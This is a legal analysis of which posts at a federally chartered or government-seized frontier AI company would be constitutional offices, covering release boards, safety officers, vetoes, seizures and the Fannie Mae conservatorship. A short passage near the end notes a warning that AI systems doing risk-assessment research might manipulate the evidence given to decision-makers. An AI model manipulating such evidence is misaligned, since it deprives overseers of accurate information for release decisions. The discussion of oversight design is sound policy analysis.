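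The TVA also has powers that no ordinary electricity company has in its own right. It can take private land for public use in the name of the United States, and it has its own police. The Supreme Court therefore described it in *Thacker* as "something of a hybrid" of governmental and commercial functions. In that case, a man was injured when a boat hit a power line that TVA workers were raising from the Tennessee River, and the Court had to decide whether he could sue. As the Eleventh Circuit later summarized the Court's test, the TVA has no immunity for commercial conduct, "the kind of thing any power company might do".

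Applied to an AI developer, that test would ask whether an executive's act is the kind of thing any AI company might do. But *Thacker* was about immunity from lawsuits, and a court could decide that selling power is commercial for that purpose while still treating the people in charge as officers. The test is also hard to apply. In *Is Transmission of Electricity a “Governmental Function?”*, Pierce (2019) noted that the Court seemed to think it was easy to classify electricity transmission as commercial or governmental, and he disagreed. Classifying the training of a model with both civilian and military uses would be at least as hard.

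### Ordinary purchasing and staffing

An AI developer buys servers, rents offices and hires engineers on standard terms. Most of this work does not involve significant authority, even under OLC's 2007 view, because the staff who do it usually act for a superior who holds the legal power. A recruiter who makes offers within a budget someone else set is an employee.

The final say over the largest contracts, by contrast, is more likely than not a significant power. An executive whom the charter authorizes to commit $40 billion to a new data center has at least as much responsibility as the agent of fortifications in Marshall's 1823 circuit decision. This prediction is based on that decision and the executive branch's own opinions, and a court that took the timber agent as its model could reach the opposite conclusion.

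Hiring is generally not an exercise of governmental power, but the 2007 opinion counted the power to appoint or remove other officeholders as sovereign authority. Choosing a chief executive might therefore qualify if that post is itself an office, though choosing a research engineer would not.

### Deciding who gets a restricted model

Suppose a new model is very good at finding flaws in software, and the company offers it only to approved hospitals, banks and utilities. Private developers also restrict who can use their models, so the decision looks commercial. It would look most commercial if rejected applicants could buy a similar model elsewhere.

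The Justice Department's 2007 list of sovereign powers included granting licenses and setting the rules for public access to government property. A model owned by a government-run company could count as government property. If Congress made it illegal to use this kind of model without the company's approval, that approval would be almost the same as a license, and the person with standing authority to grant or refuse it would almost certainly exercise significant authority.

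The harder case is a charter that requires the company to allocate scarce access "in the national interest" but makes nothing illegal. A refusal would not restrict what the applicant may lawfully do, though it could deny a hospital the best available defense against hackers. The closest precedent is probably *Buckley*, which held that only officers may decide who is eligible for public funds. By analogy, the executive who writes the eligibility rules probably has significant authority, while a clerk who checks applications against them does not. Rejecting a customer for purely commercial reasons, such as unpaid bills, should not count as significant authority for either.

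### Setting security rules that bind outside users

The company might require customers to keep its models on isolated computers and report any theft of the weights within an hour. If these rules are only contract terms, a customer who breaks them loses access and perhaps has to pay damages. Any cloud provider can impose similar terms, so imposing them is probably not in itself an exercise of governmental power.

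If the charter lets the company impose the same rules on people who never agreed to them, the company is regulating. This is the clearest case among the four groups of powers, because *Buckley* reserved rulemaking to officers and the consent argument no longer applies. Rulemaking can be significant authority even when the rules bind only a few parties. OLC counted the Open Market Committee's regulations as significant authority, though they mainly govern the twelve Reserve Banks. A security code for the five or six companies able to train frontier models would probably count too.

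The distinction between running a business and exercising governmental power would also be less clear if Congress made it a crime to breach the company's contract terms. Customers would still have agreed to the terms, but whoever changed them would also be changing the criminal law. A court would have good reason to treat such changes as rulemaking, especially if customers had to accept every later change.

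### Supplying military and intelligence agencies

A private supplier who sells flour to the army is not an officer, as one congressman pointed out in the 1806 debate over contractors. The managers of a government-run AI company, by contrast, would be handling the government's own supplies. The Justice Department's 2007 opinion, in discussing sovereign authority over public resources, cites an 1853 Attorney General's opinion on military storekeepers, who oversaw the receipt, safekeeping and distribution of military stores. A manager who controls which military units get a model, and when, is more like one of these storekeepers than like a flour supplier.

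Military command is a separate power, which the 2007 opinion treats as sovereign even when it does not involve carrying out a statute. A company official who could direct an air force unit to use a model against a particular target would be exercising command, but an engineer who keeps the model running for the unit would not. No private business could claim that power as its own. The opinion also covers negotiating with foreign governments, so an executive with continuing authority to agree with an ally's intelligence service on how to share a model would very likely have significant authority as well.

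The least certain case is the power to refuse particular uses of a model. When Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons, it was a private company setting the terms of a sale. A government-run developer might adopt the same restriction as a matter of product design, and the Defense Department could avoid it by ordering a different version. But if the developer's charter made its refusal final, its board would be deciding which weapons the United States may use. That decision would bind the government on a major question of military policy and would be very hard to call ordinary business.

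## Status of each post at a federally chartered AI company

The wording of a government-run developer's charter would largely determine which of the people who exercise its powers are officers. Suppose Congress charters a company that is clearly part of the federal government. It trains frontier models and supplies them to federal agencies, researchers and paying customers. The charter creates the posts of director, chair, chief executive and chief safety officer, sets up a release board, and requires the company's evaluators to test every new model. The directors create the other posts through bylaws, and at least some courts would accept those posts as "established by law".

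The company is assumed to have no power over anyone who hasn't signed a contract with it. This is a cautious assumption, because anyone with the power to regulate other AI developers would almost certainly be an officer.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI divide the work

Anthropic and OpenAI publish enough of their internal rules to suggest realistic duties for each post. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in-house experts assess the risks of the company's models and draft a report. Other staff criticize it, and the report and criticism go to the chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and how the company will proceed with development and deployment, so they can delay a training run or a launch.

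The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then tell the directors what they decided. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other developers' models already create, the directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. The Trust is a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company.

OpenAI separates advice from decisions more sharply. Its internal Safety Advisory Group can recommend approving a launch, running more tests or adding protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders can accept or reject that advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions. Delaware News (2025), the state government's news service, reported that the committee can also halt a model's release even if the company's risk thresholds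 would allow it.

OpenAI and Anthropic both try to keep any one person from having sole control of their model weights. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists multi-party approval and detailed logging among the protections for unreleased weights. In 2024, Anthropic set out plans to give staff only temporary access, after they had stated a reason, used a hardware security device and obtained another employee's approval (Anthropic 2026).

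Anthropic describes its policy as voluntary and can change it if the board agrees. If Congress copied the same division of labor into a charter, the Responsible Scaling Officer would hold the power of approval under federal law, even though the daily work might be the same.

### The posts under three definitions

The table compares the *Lucia* majority's approach with Justice Thomas's broader one and Justice Sotomayor's narrower one. Every post in the table is continuing, because its duties would pass to the next holder. The last column gives the confidence in the answer under *Lucia*, which is current law.

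| Post and assumed powers | *Lucia* majority | Thomas | Sotomayor | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director: votes on the budget, release policy and the choice of chief executive | Officer | Officer | Officer | Fairly high |
| Chair: a director who also sets the agenda | Officer | Officer | Officer | Fairly high |
| Chief executive: makes release decisions and the company's major commitments | Officer | Officer | Officer | Fairly high |
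| Finance and procurement chief: can sign contracts of up to $500 million alone | Probably an officer | Probably an officer | Probably an officer | Low |
| Head of model training: draws up plans that the chief executive must approve | Probably an employee | Probably an officer | Employee | Medium |
| Chief safety officer who only reports concerns | Employee | Officer | Employee | High |
| Chief safety officer who can stop a deployment until the directors lift the stop | Probably an officer | Officer | Probably an employee | Medium |
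| Release board member who advises the directors | Employee | Officer | Employee | High |
| Release board member with a vote on a binding veto | Officer | Officer | Officer | Fairly high |
| Security chief: controls staff access to the model weights | Probably an employee | Probably an officer | Probably an employee | Medium |
| Evaluator: tests models and reports the results | Employee | Probably an officer | Employee | High |
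| Research engineer: runs experiments for a manager | Employee | Probably an employee | Employee | High |

The remaining doubt about the directors and the chief executive is whether running a business counts as governmental power. It probably does here, because they control the company's largest commitments. The directors also choose the chief executive, and the Congressional Research Service notes that Supreme Court decisions have suggested, without squarely deciding, that the power to appoint an officer is itself significant authority.

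Release decisions strengthen the case. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A private company can make that choice about its own products, but the head of a chartered company who made it would be deciding when federal agencies and the public may use something the government owns.

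The chair probably needs no separate analysis, since setting an agenda adds little to the power a director already has by voting. But a chair or director can also hold an executive post. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Daniela Amodei is the company's president and chairs its board, and the chief executive is also a director. At a chartered company, a finance chief who also sat on the board would be an officer because of the board seat, even if running the finance department were an employee's job.

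### The finance and procurement chief

All three definitions give the same answer for the finance chief, but only if buying things for the company can be significant authority, which the courts have not settled. The amount of money alone is a poor guide to how significant the authority is. If the directors adopt a plan to buy 200,000 chips from a named supplier at an agreed price, the finance chief who signs the $400 million order is carrying out their decision. Choosing between an American supplier and a cheaper foreign one, with no instructions from the directors, involves far more judgment and probably some national policy.

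The finance chief's status depends on how much the directors leave the finance chief to decide. If the chief executive had to approve every order above a few million dollars, the finance chief would probably be an employee. A safety review of large contracts, like the one Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer carries out, would not have the same effect, because the reviewer checks only whether the contract fits the safety policy. The finance chief would still choose the supplier and settle the price.

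### The release board as an adviser

Suppose the charter reads: "The release board shall review each new model and advise the directors whether to release it." The board's eleven scientists study a model that is unusually good at designing viruses. They vote seven to four against releasing it and send the directors a long explanation.

The directors can release the model that afternoon. They might look reckless and some of the scientists might resign in protest, but the vote changes nobody's legal position. The members are therefore employees under *Lucia*, for the same reason that Preventive Services Task Force members were employees before the Affordable Care Act. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group works in much the same way, since the company's leaders can reject its recommendations.

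Congress could give the scientists somewhat more influence without changing their status. For example, it could require the directors to wait for the board's report before deciding, or to publish their reasons for rejecting its advice. Those rules would pressure the directors but leave the decision to them.

Under Thomas's approach, the members would already be officers, because "shall review" gives them a continuing duty under a statute.

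### The release board with a veto

Suppose Congress adds one sentence to the charter: "The company may not release a model that the release board has rejected." The same scientists run the same tests and again vote seven to four against the model. This time the directors and the chief executive cannot lawfully release it, even if they all think the scientists are wrong. Federal agencies that were counting on the model have to do without it.

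That sentence probably turns eleven employees into officers. Their posts were already federal and continuing, and now a federal statute makes their judgment binding on the company. Sotomayor would reach the same result because the rejection is final. It makes no difference if the scientists are unpaid. The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) still holds that a post can be an office without pay, though it acknowledges that the Supreme Court continues to treat a statutory salary as relevant.

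This comparison with the Task Force has a weakness. The Task Force's votes bind private insurers, while the release board's bind only the company, which is part of the government. A quality inspector at a government printing plant can also reject a batch of passports, and nobody would want the Senate involved in hiring the inspector. If a veto over the government's own product is enough to make someone an officer, it is unclear why the inspector isn't one.

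The release board has to decide how much danger the public should accept in return for a useful model, whereas the inspector checks the passports against a specification that someone else wrote. OpenAI describes its own finding that a model has or hasn't crossed a risk threshold as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Its Safety and Security Committee has even more room for judgment, because it can stop a release that the thresholds allow.

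Congress could make the release board more like the inspector by writing a charter that requires it to reject any model scoring above 60 percent on a specified virology test and allows no other grounds for rejection. The members would then have almost nothing to decide. According to the Congressional Research Service, it is unclear whether final decisions of this "ministerial" kind count as significant authority. Such a rule would also control the technology poorly, because AI changes quickly and the test would soon be out of date.

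Two rulings about Washington's airports offer some support for treating a veto as federal power. Congress had set up a board of review, with nine of its own members, that could veto major decisions of the authority running the airports. In 1991, the Supreme Court held that this violated the separation of powers, because the board had federal powers and Congress had too much control over its membership. Congress then changed the board's powers and membership qualifications, but a federal appeals court held that the board was still exercising federal power under congressional control. Both courts objected to Congress's role, so neither ruling shows that a member of such a board is an officer.

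The scientists' power could also fall between advice and a veto. If the directors could override a rejection by a two-thirds vote, the scientists would probably still be officers under *Lucia*, since a rejection would take away the directors' usual power to decide by a simple majority. The answer is less clear under Sotomayor's test, because the directors could have the last word. A rejection that only delayed a launch for 30 days would be a closer case under both tests.

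The charter could instead borrow from OpenAI's structure, in which the members of the Safety and Security Committee sit on the board of the company's nonprofit parent. A chartered company could give the veto to a committee of its own directors, who are probably officers anyway. Outside scientists could advise the committee as employees. The arrangement would fail if the committee had to follow their advice, because the scientists would then hold the veto again.

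Congress could also reverse the change later. The Congressional Research Service lists removing duties from a post as one way to fix an appointments problem, so deleting the veto sentence should return the scientists to employee status.

### A chief safety officer who reports concerns

Suppose the charter requires the chief safety officer to "report serious risks to the chief executive and the directors". The holder can attend every board meeting, read every test result and recommend canceling a launch, but cannot cancel it. Under *Lucia* and Sotomayor's test, the holder is an employee despite the title "officer". Thomas would probably disagree, since reporting risks would be a continuing statutory duty.

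A chief safety officer at a chartered company who can propose new rules is an adviser if someone else has to adopt them. Private developers give some senior staff a similar role. OpenAI's head of preparedness and head of safety systems can propose changes to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, while its legal department runs the process for updating the framework.

The power to interpret the rules could be more significant. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgment calls about how to interpret and apply its policy. If a chartered company's safety rules determined which models it could lawfully release, and the chief safety officer's interpretation of them were binding, it would be misleading to call the post a reporting role, because the officer could block a launch by reading a rule strictly.

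### A chief safety officer who can stop a deployment

Suppose the charter instead reads: "The chief safety officer may stop any deployment. A stop remains in force until the directors lift it." The holder is then probably an officer under *Lucia*, because a stop takes effect without anyone else's approval and can last indefinitely if the directors do nothing. The Congressional Research Service reads *Lucia* as suggesting that the power to make a decision with "independent effect" may be enough by itself to make someone an officer.

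Sotomayor would probably call this person an employee because the directors can reverse the decision. That seems an odd result if the directors meet once a month. A four-week stop could keep hospitals from using a model during a wave of cyberattacks, and reversing it afterwards wouldn't undo the harm.

The current cases could also be read to make officers of too many people. An engineer on the night shift can halt a launch because the servers are failing, but is surely not an officer. The chief safety officer differs partly in the kind of judgment involved and partly in the source of the power, since the night engineer uses a power that belongs to a manager.

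Congress could use the same distinction to keep the chief safety officer an employee. It could give the power to stop deployments to the chief executive, who could delegate it to the chief safety officer under written instructions and revoke the delegation at any time. If the instructions were detailed, for example requiring a stop whenever a test found a certain kind of fault, there would be a good argument that the chief safety officer resembles the line staff whom OLC treats as employees. The argument would be weaker if the instructions left the decision to the chief safety officer's judgment.

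This arrangement has a serious drawback for safety, because a chief executive under pressure to launch could withdraw the power on the day the chief safety officer wanted to use it. Giving the power directly to the chief safety officer makes the post more independent, but that independence also makes it look more like an office.

If Congress copied Anthropic's rule and required both the chief executive and the chief safety officer to approve each release, either one could block a release. The chief safety officer would then very likely be an officer of the United States, especially if the charter provided no way to resolve a disagreement.

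### The head of model training

The head of model training is probably an employee rather than an officer, because this report assumes that the chief executive must approve the head's plans. The head still decides what goes into a model, and those choices may matter more than anything the directors do.

The answer would be much less certain if the charter gave the final decision to the head of model training. Training a model binds nobody outside the company, but the head of training might build in a refusal to help choose military targets, and that restriction would affect every military unit that received the model. Building restrictions into the government's own models could well be significant policymaking, unlike the routine internal work that OLC leaves to non-officers. The argument is respectable, but whether a court would find it sufficient is a guess.

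New legislation could also change the post. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over building better AI systems. Suppose Congress passed such a limit and required the head of model training to certify that each training run complied with it. If the certificate only informed a regulator, the head would probably still be an employee under *Lucia*. If a run were illegal without the certificate, and deciding whether to grant it required real judgment, the head would have something close to a licensing power over the company's research.

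### The security chief

A security chief who decides which staff can access the model weights does a more technical version of guarding a building, one of OLC's standard examples of non-officer work. This suggests that the chief is an employee, even though a theft of the weights could do far more damage than a break-in.

The comparison with building security would fail if the security chief also decided which military units or which allied governments could have a copy of the weights. The power to make either decision would probably make the chief an officer.

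Multi-party approval makes it harder to tell whether someone is an officer or an employee. Suppose the charter forbids any transfer of the weights unless the chief executive and the security chief both agree. This rule limits each one's power to transfer the weights but also lets each block the other. The security chief could still be an employee if the only permitted ground for refusal is that the recipient's computers fail a fixed security standard, because that power is narrow. If the security chief may refuse because the transfer seems unwise, the two share a policy decision, and the security chief is probably an officer.

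### Evaluators inside and outside the company

An in-house evaluator is an employee under *Lucia*, even when the test results are alarming. A frontier developer might employ dozens of evaluators, so Thomas's approach could force the company to make dozens of formal appointments for jobs with no decision-making power.

Outside evaluators working inside a chartered company would usually not be officers if an independent organization continued to employ them, because they would not hold a position in the federal government. Amodei wants AI companies to accept "embedded evaluators", outsiders with the kind of access that employees have, and Anthropic has begun working with some. Such access would not give evaluators authority over a chartered company.

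Outside evaluators hired by the company itself for one model at a time would probably not hold continuing posts. OLC notes that the Supreme Court implied in *Freytag* that special masters, experts hired by courts on a "temporary, episodic basis" to help with particular cases, are not officers.

A chartered company could copy Anthropic's system of outside review without making the reviewers officers, because the reviewers have influence but no power to decide. At least one reviewer must examine Anthropic's risk report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers see a version with very few redactions and publish their criticisms. Anthropic wants their judgments to carry "significant weight" with the public and its own employees, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the decision.

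### Technical influence and legal authority

Suppose one researcher at the chartered company invented its main training method and understands it better than anyone else. The chief executive has followed all 40 of her recommendations about which models to train. She almost certainly has more effect on the company's future than most of its directors. She is still an employee, because her recommendations have no legal effect until the chief executive approves them.

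In *Andrade v. Regnery*, the layoff case, the appeals court called it "an everyday occurrence" for staff to devise policies and even carry them out. The Congressional Research Service notes that the court required an appointed official to have final authority over putting the policy into effect.

One objection is that this lets whoever holds the company's real power avoid the Appointments Clause. The Senate could confirm a respected former general as chief executive, and the general could sign whatever the researcher recommended. Voters would know to blame the general, who wouldn't have understood the decision. The problem is worse at an AI company than at most agencies because very few people can judge the technical advice and the company may have to act within days.

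The problem raised in the objection is real, but counting influence as authority would be unworkable. The researcher would have become an officer at some point between her first recommendation and her fortieth, as the chief executive came to trust her. Nobody could say when she needed a new appointment, or which of her earlier actions were open to challenge. If a new chief executive ignored her, she would presumably become an employee again. Under a test based on the powers of a post, the company at least knows before someone starts work whether that person must be appointed as an officer.

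The Clause also makes an identifiable official responsible for using federal power, a narrower purpose than ensuring that experts run the government. The general can ask for a second opinion, refuse to sign and answer questions from Congress. If the researcher's advice is disastrous, it is reasonable to blame the general for relying on it.

That reply works only if the superior can actually refuse. If the researcher starts each training run herself and the approval form reaches the chief executive a week later, the researcher is making the decision. A court could reasonably find that the chief executive lacked the final authority that *Andrade* requires. It might ask whether the chief executive had ever rejected a recommendation, had enough information to do so and saw the proposal before the work began. The cases don't establish how careful an official's review must be, so reading a two-page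 summary before signing it is probably enough.

A formal rule requiring deference could matter more than a habit of deferring. If a bylaw required the chief executive to accept the researcher's safety findings unless they were clearly wrong, those findings would have legal weight, by analogy with the SEC's deference to its judges' findings in *Lucia*. The researcher might then be an officer even if she could not make the final decision.

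Some technical power has no legal basis. A senior engineer might have the passwords to copy the model weights or secretly change how a model behaves, and appointing that engineer as an officer would not reduce the danger. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate AI research, developers limit the ability of all insiders, including the chief executive and the "most privileged technical employees", to get around the company's rules on using its models.

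AI models could also strongly influence these decisions. Anthropic expects that AI systems might eventually do much of the research and analysis behind its risk assessments, and warns that they might be able to manipulate the evidence. A chief executive who approved a model's report would depend on the model's work much as the general depends on the researcher's. The Clause would not require anyone to appoint the model, but whoever had the legal power to approve the release would still need a valid appointment.

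Congress could make it easier for the chief executive to disagree with the experts. The charter could require the company to send internal criticism to the decision-makers along with the risk report, as Anthropic does. It could also give the chief executive a small technical staff independent of the training team and bar any launch until a few days after the report arrives. The researcher would probably remain the most influential person in the company, but the chief executive would have better grounds for overruling her and enough time to do it.

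## Managers and directors of a seized AI company

Unlike a federally chartered AI company, a seized one would not owe its existence to Congress. Private investors founded it, and its directors and managers held their jobs before the seizure. The government might also intend to give the company back, which matters because the *Lebron* test requires permanent federal control. The person who runs it in the meantime may hold a post created only by executive order, not by statute.

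A seizure also brings together people with quite different legal positions. The federal official who takes control, such as a cabinet secretary, normally holds a federal office already and may install a manager to run the company. The existing directors, executives and staff may stay on. A seizure could make the installed manager an officer of the United States without changing the directors' private status.

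### The takeover of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

The closest modern comparison is the rescue of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy home loans from banks, turn them into securities and promise to pay investors if borrowers default. Both companies were close to collapse in 2008. That July, Congress created the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) and let its director appoint the agency as conservator of either company to reorganize it, restore it to health or wind it up. The director put both into conservatorship in September.

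The agency took over all the rights and powers of the companies, their shareholders and their boards. The Treasury promised money to keep the companies solvent. In return it received senior preferred stock and warrants to buy 79.9 percent of each company's common stock.

### Why Fannie Mae stayed private

Caroline Herron worked at Fannie Mae as a contractor after the takeover. She helped with a Treasury program that paid mortgage companies to ease the terms of struggling homeowners' loans. She complained that Fannie Mae was enrolling people it knew would never qualify for permanent help, partly to justify executive bonuses. In January 2010 Fannie Mae ended her work there. She sued the company and three of its managers, claiming among other things that they had violated her First Amendment rights by punishing her for speaking up. That claim could succeed only if Fannie Mae was part of the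 government.

The federal appeals court in Washington ruled against Herron in *Herron v. Fannie Mae* (2017). Judge Sentelle wrote that Fannie Mae met two parts of the *Lebron* test, because Congress had created it to serve public goals, but failed the third, which requires permanent government control. Although the conservatorship had no end date, the court reasoned that the government's control was "indefinite but temporary" because its purpose, to make Fannie Mae stable again, was temporary by nature.

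Herron had argued that federal control was pervasive and that the government alone would decide the company's future. Sentelle conceded that this was "not without some appeal". The trial judge had dismissed the claim even after assuming that the government would never let Fannie Mae return to private hands. Herron also relied on the 2015 Amtrak decision, which emphasized practical control. The appeals court answered that *Lebron* had already established permanent control over Amtrak, so the Supreme Court had no reason to reconsider the permanence requirement in 2015.

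The court gave another reason, which proved weaker. It thought that the FHFA became a private party itself when, as conservator, it stepped into Fannie Mae's "private shoes".

A second appeals court reached the same conclusion in a foreclosure case. Two Rhode Island borrowers had defaulted on their loans, and Fannie Mae had sold their properties without going to court, as state law and their mortgages allowed. The borrowers claimed that the Constitution entitled them to a hearing first. Lynch (2021), in *Montilla v. Federal National Mortgage Association*, held that neither Fannie Mae nor the FHFA as conservator had acted as the government. Federal control was not permanent, even though it had lasted almost thirteen years. The Treasury's stock and warrants did not change the conclusion, because nothing required the Treasury to keep them.

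Neither case was about appointments, but *Herron* involved people in a similar position to executives at a seized AI company. Herron claimed that a senior vice president, a program director and the acting chief compliance officer were acting for the United States. The claim failed because their employer was private. Executives at a seized AI company would have an even better argument that they don't act for the United States, since Congress created Fannie Mae but not their company. Doing government work would not necessarily weaken that argument. Fannie Mae ran the mortgage program under a 2009 agreement that made it the Treasury's agent, and the court still treated it as private.

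### Why its conservator exercised executive power

About two weeks after the Rhode Island decision, the U.S. Supreme Court addressed the conservator's own powers in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021). Under a deal between the FHFA and the Treasury, the two companies paid the Treasury nearly all their net worth every quarter, keeping only a reserve. Shareholders sued, arguing among other things that the FHFA's structure was unconstitutional because the President could dismiss its director only for cause.

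A lawyer whom the Court had invited to defend that job protection argued that a conservator steps into the shoes of a private party, so the FHFA does not wield executive power in that role. The Court disagreed. The FHFA's authority came from a special statute, which the agency had to interpret to know what it must do and what it could not do. The Court said that interpreting a law in order to carry it out is the very essence of executing it.

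The U.S. Supreme Court also pointed to powers that most conservators lack:

- The FHFA could put its own interests and the public's ahead of the company's.
- The statute shielded its business decisions from review by the courts.
- It could order shareholders, directors and executives to perform particular functions.
- It could issue subpoenas.
- It could put a company into conservatorship and name itself as the conservator.

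For these reasons, the Court concluded, the FHFA "clearly exercises executive power".

### How both rulings can be right

*Herron* concerned the status of a company, while *Collins* concerned the power of a federal agency that controlled it. A company can remain private even when the person running it is a government officer.

The cases also involved different acts. Any mortgage lender might hold a contract right to sell a house after a default, and Lynch noted that the borrowers had not accused the FHFA of using any other power. The FHFA could put the public's interests ahead of the company's only because a statute authorized it. Soon after *Collins*, the U.S. government (2021) drew a similar distinction, arguing that the decision was consistent with rulings that the FHFA is not a government actor when it conducts financial transactions for the two companies. The government was defending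 itself against shareholders at the time, but the distinction seems sound.

Lynch had relied on *O'Melveny & Myers v. FDIC* (1994), a Supreme Court case about the receiver of a failed savings bank. *Collins* declined to rely on that case because it did not help explain the FHFA's distinctive authority. The idea that a federal conservator becomes private is therefore weaker than it was in 2017. *Collins* left intact the separate holding about permanent control, which is the holding that keeps a seized company's directors and staff outside the Appointments Clause.

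In 2018 a federal judge in Rhode Island held that government control over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac was "effectively permanent", because only the government could decide when to end it. Lynch's court rejected that reasoning. Four advocacy groups, including the National Housing Law Project, argued that *Lebron* should not be the only test, and that a company's act can count as the government's own if the government is closely enough connected to it. Lynch did not address that argument, because the court had already held that the FHFA acted privately, a premise that *Collins* has since weakened. As the rulings stand, the government can run a huge business for more than a decade while the people it fires or evicts have no constitutional claim against it. By the same logic, the company's chief executive would not need a constitutional appointment.

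A decent reply to the objection about appointments is that the conservator is an officer, so the public knows whom to blame. That reply depends on the conservator making the important decisions. The head of a housing agency can probably judge a proposal about dividends, but a cabinet secretary who seized an AI developer might have to leave most decisions about training and safety to whoever was running it. Installing that person as the company's chief executive, rather than as a federal manager, would keep a very powerful job outside the Appointments Clause.

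### The steel presidents of 1952

During the Korean War, President Harry Truman tried to prevent a steel strike by seizing most of the country's mills. *Executive Order 10340* (Truman Library, 1952) directed the Secretary of Commerce to take possession of the mills and run them. He could act through such "persons as he may designate", but the order did not create a manager's post. The companies' managements were to continue their work unless the Secretary said otherwise. He had to return the mills once national defense no longer required him to hold them and he had reason to think they would keep running.

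The Secretary, Charles Sawyer, sent each company president a telegram, which is reproduced in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Transcript of Record* (1952). Sawyer called on him "as a loyal and patriotic citizen" and appointed him Operating Manager for the United States. Each manager was to fly the American flag, keep separate books for the period of government operation and otherwise follow existing practices. In a formal order the same day, Sawyer made the designations "until further notice", subject to his supervision, and declared that the companies' staff "are serving the Government of the United States".

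Benjamin Fairless, the president of United States Steel, accepted his post under protest. At oral argument in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the companies' lawyer read the U.S. Supreme Court the reply in which Fairless denied that Sawyer or Truman had any authority to take the mills. The Court held that the seizure was unlawful, so it did not have to decide what kind of post Fairless had held during it.

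One can reasonably argue that Fairless held an office. Sawyer, a cabinet member, had used the word "appointed" and had given him a title that ended in "for the United States". He also wrote in his telegram that if the recipient was not acting as chief executive, it was meant for whoever was. The job would therefore have passed to the company's next president, and Chief Justice Marshall identified a continuing position by that kind of succession.

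Sawyer's designations probably did not create offices. The steel presidents already ran the mills under powers from their own boards, and mostly went on doing so. State officials are a useful analogy, since they keep their state offices when a federal law adds to their duties. The Office of Legal Counsel adds the condition that the official must not come to wield primarily federal power. A company president who makes the same steel for the same customers seems to be in much the same position. Truman's order also left wages and working conditions, the subject of the dispute, for Sawyer to decide rather than the operating managers.

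An order that named an AI company's chief executive as "operating manager" and told her to carry on as before would probably have the same effect. The effect would be different if the order let her decide, over her board's objections, which foreign customers should lose access to the company's models, because she would then be making trade and security policy with power that no board had given her.

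### A federal manager for six months

In a more intrusive hypothetical order, the President responds to a serious theft of model weights by placing a frontier AI company under a federal manager for six months, and reserves the right to renew. The Secretary of Commerce chooses an outsider, a retired telecommunications executive. The company may not release a model without her approval, and she controls all access to the weights. The directors, executives and staff keep their jobs, and the shareholders keep their shares. The order cites the President's general constitutional powers but no statute.

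The company stays private, because Congress did not create it and six months of control is not permanent. The manager's post, though, is probably federal, because the order created it, the Secretary filled it, and she answers to him. The Office of Legal Counsel notes that in *Hartwell* the Supreme Court described an office as a public position "conferred by the appointment of government", which fits her post well. Government lawyers could reply that she only uses the company's own right to hold back its products. That reply is difficult to sustain under *Collins* if the order requires her to put national security ahead of the company's interests.

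Her post is probably continuing as well, although six months is short. If she resigned, a successor would take over the same duties, and courts have treated special prosecutors as officers even though their jobs ended with their cases. Each renewal would strengthen the argument, although the Office of Legal Counsel's warning about posts that expire and renew mainly concerns long-established offices. The answer would change if the order gave her a single task, such as moving the weights to a secure site, and her job ended when she finished it.

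The legal basis is the government's weakest point. In 1952 its lawyers conceded that they relied on no statute for the steel seizure, and they lost. In *Collins*, the U.S. Supreme Court listed that seizure among cases in which officials used power they did not lawfully possess. The Defense Production Act does not obviously help, because the powers that Rozenshtein describes leave a company's management in place. The Musk litigation showed that courts also disagree about whether a post without a statute can be an office. The company could challenge the manager's appointment if her post is an office, or argue that she has no lawful power to give orders if it is not. It would probably argue first that the whole seizure is unlawful, because winning on that point would remove her completely.

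The question of whether she has enough authority is much easier. She can stop any release and deny the company's own engineers access to the weights. The owners never agreed to obey her, so the consent argument that protects ordinary business managers does not apply to her. She would more likely be an employee if she could only recommend decisions for the Secretary to make.

If the order were lawful, then, she would probably be an officer and the directors would not be.

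### Changing one fact at a time

Each row of the table changes only one fact in the original order. The manager's status rests on the assumption that the government can show some lawful basis for the seizure.

| Change to the order | Federal manager | Directors | Confidence about the directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Probably an officer | Private | High |
| Congress creates the manager's post by statute | Officer | Private | High |
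| Control lasts "until the emergency ends" | Probably an officer | Private, if courts follow *Herron* | Medium |
| The Treasury buys all the shares and must sell them within five years | Probably an officer | Probably private | Medium |
| The Treasury buys all the shares and has no plan to sell | Probably an officer | Probably officers, if they keep real power | Low |

If Congress created a "Federal AI Manager" by statute and listed the manager's duties, the largest doubt about her constitutional status would disappear. A six-month term would also matter less, because the statute would show that Congress expected someone to perform those duties for as long as a seizure lasted.

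The directors would not become officers of the United States just because the statute let the manager give them orders. The FHFA can require the directors of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to perform certain functions, and private companies routinely obey federal orders. The directors' posts would still come from the company's charter and bylaws.

Removing the six-month limit on government control would make the manager's post more clearly continuing, but it would do little to change the directors' status. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fannie Mae Is Not a Government Actor for Constitutional Purposes* quotes the trial judge in *Herron*, who explained that Fannie Mae would have been a federal actor if the conservatorship had given the government permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. An open-ended emergency does not give the government that authority.

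After ten years, a court might still stop accepting that the control is an emergency measure. In *Montilla*, Lynch drew some support from a January 2021 statement by the Treasury and the FHFA that they had begun work on a timeline for ending the conservatorship. An AI company whose federal manager had no such plan would have a better argument that the control was permanent in practice, although both *Herron* and *Montilla* would still weigh against it.

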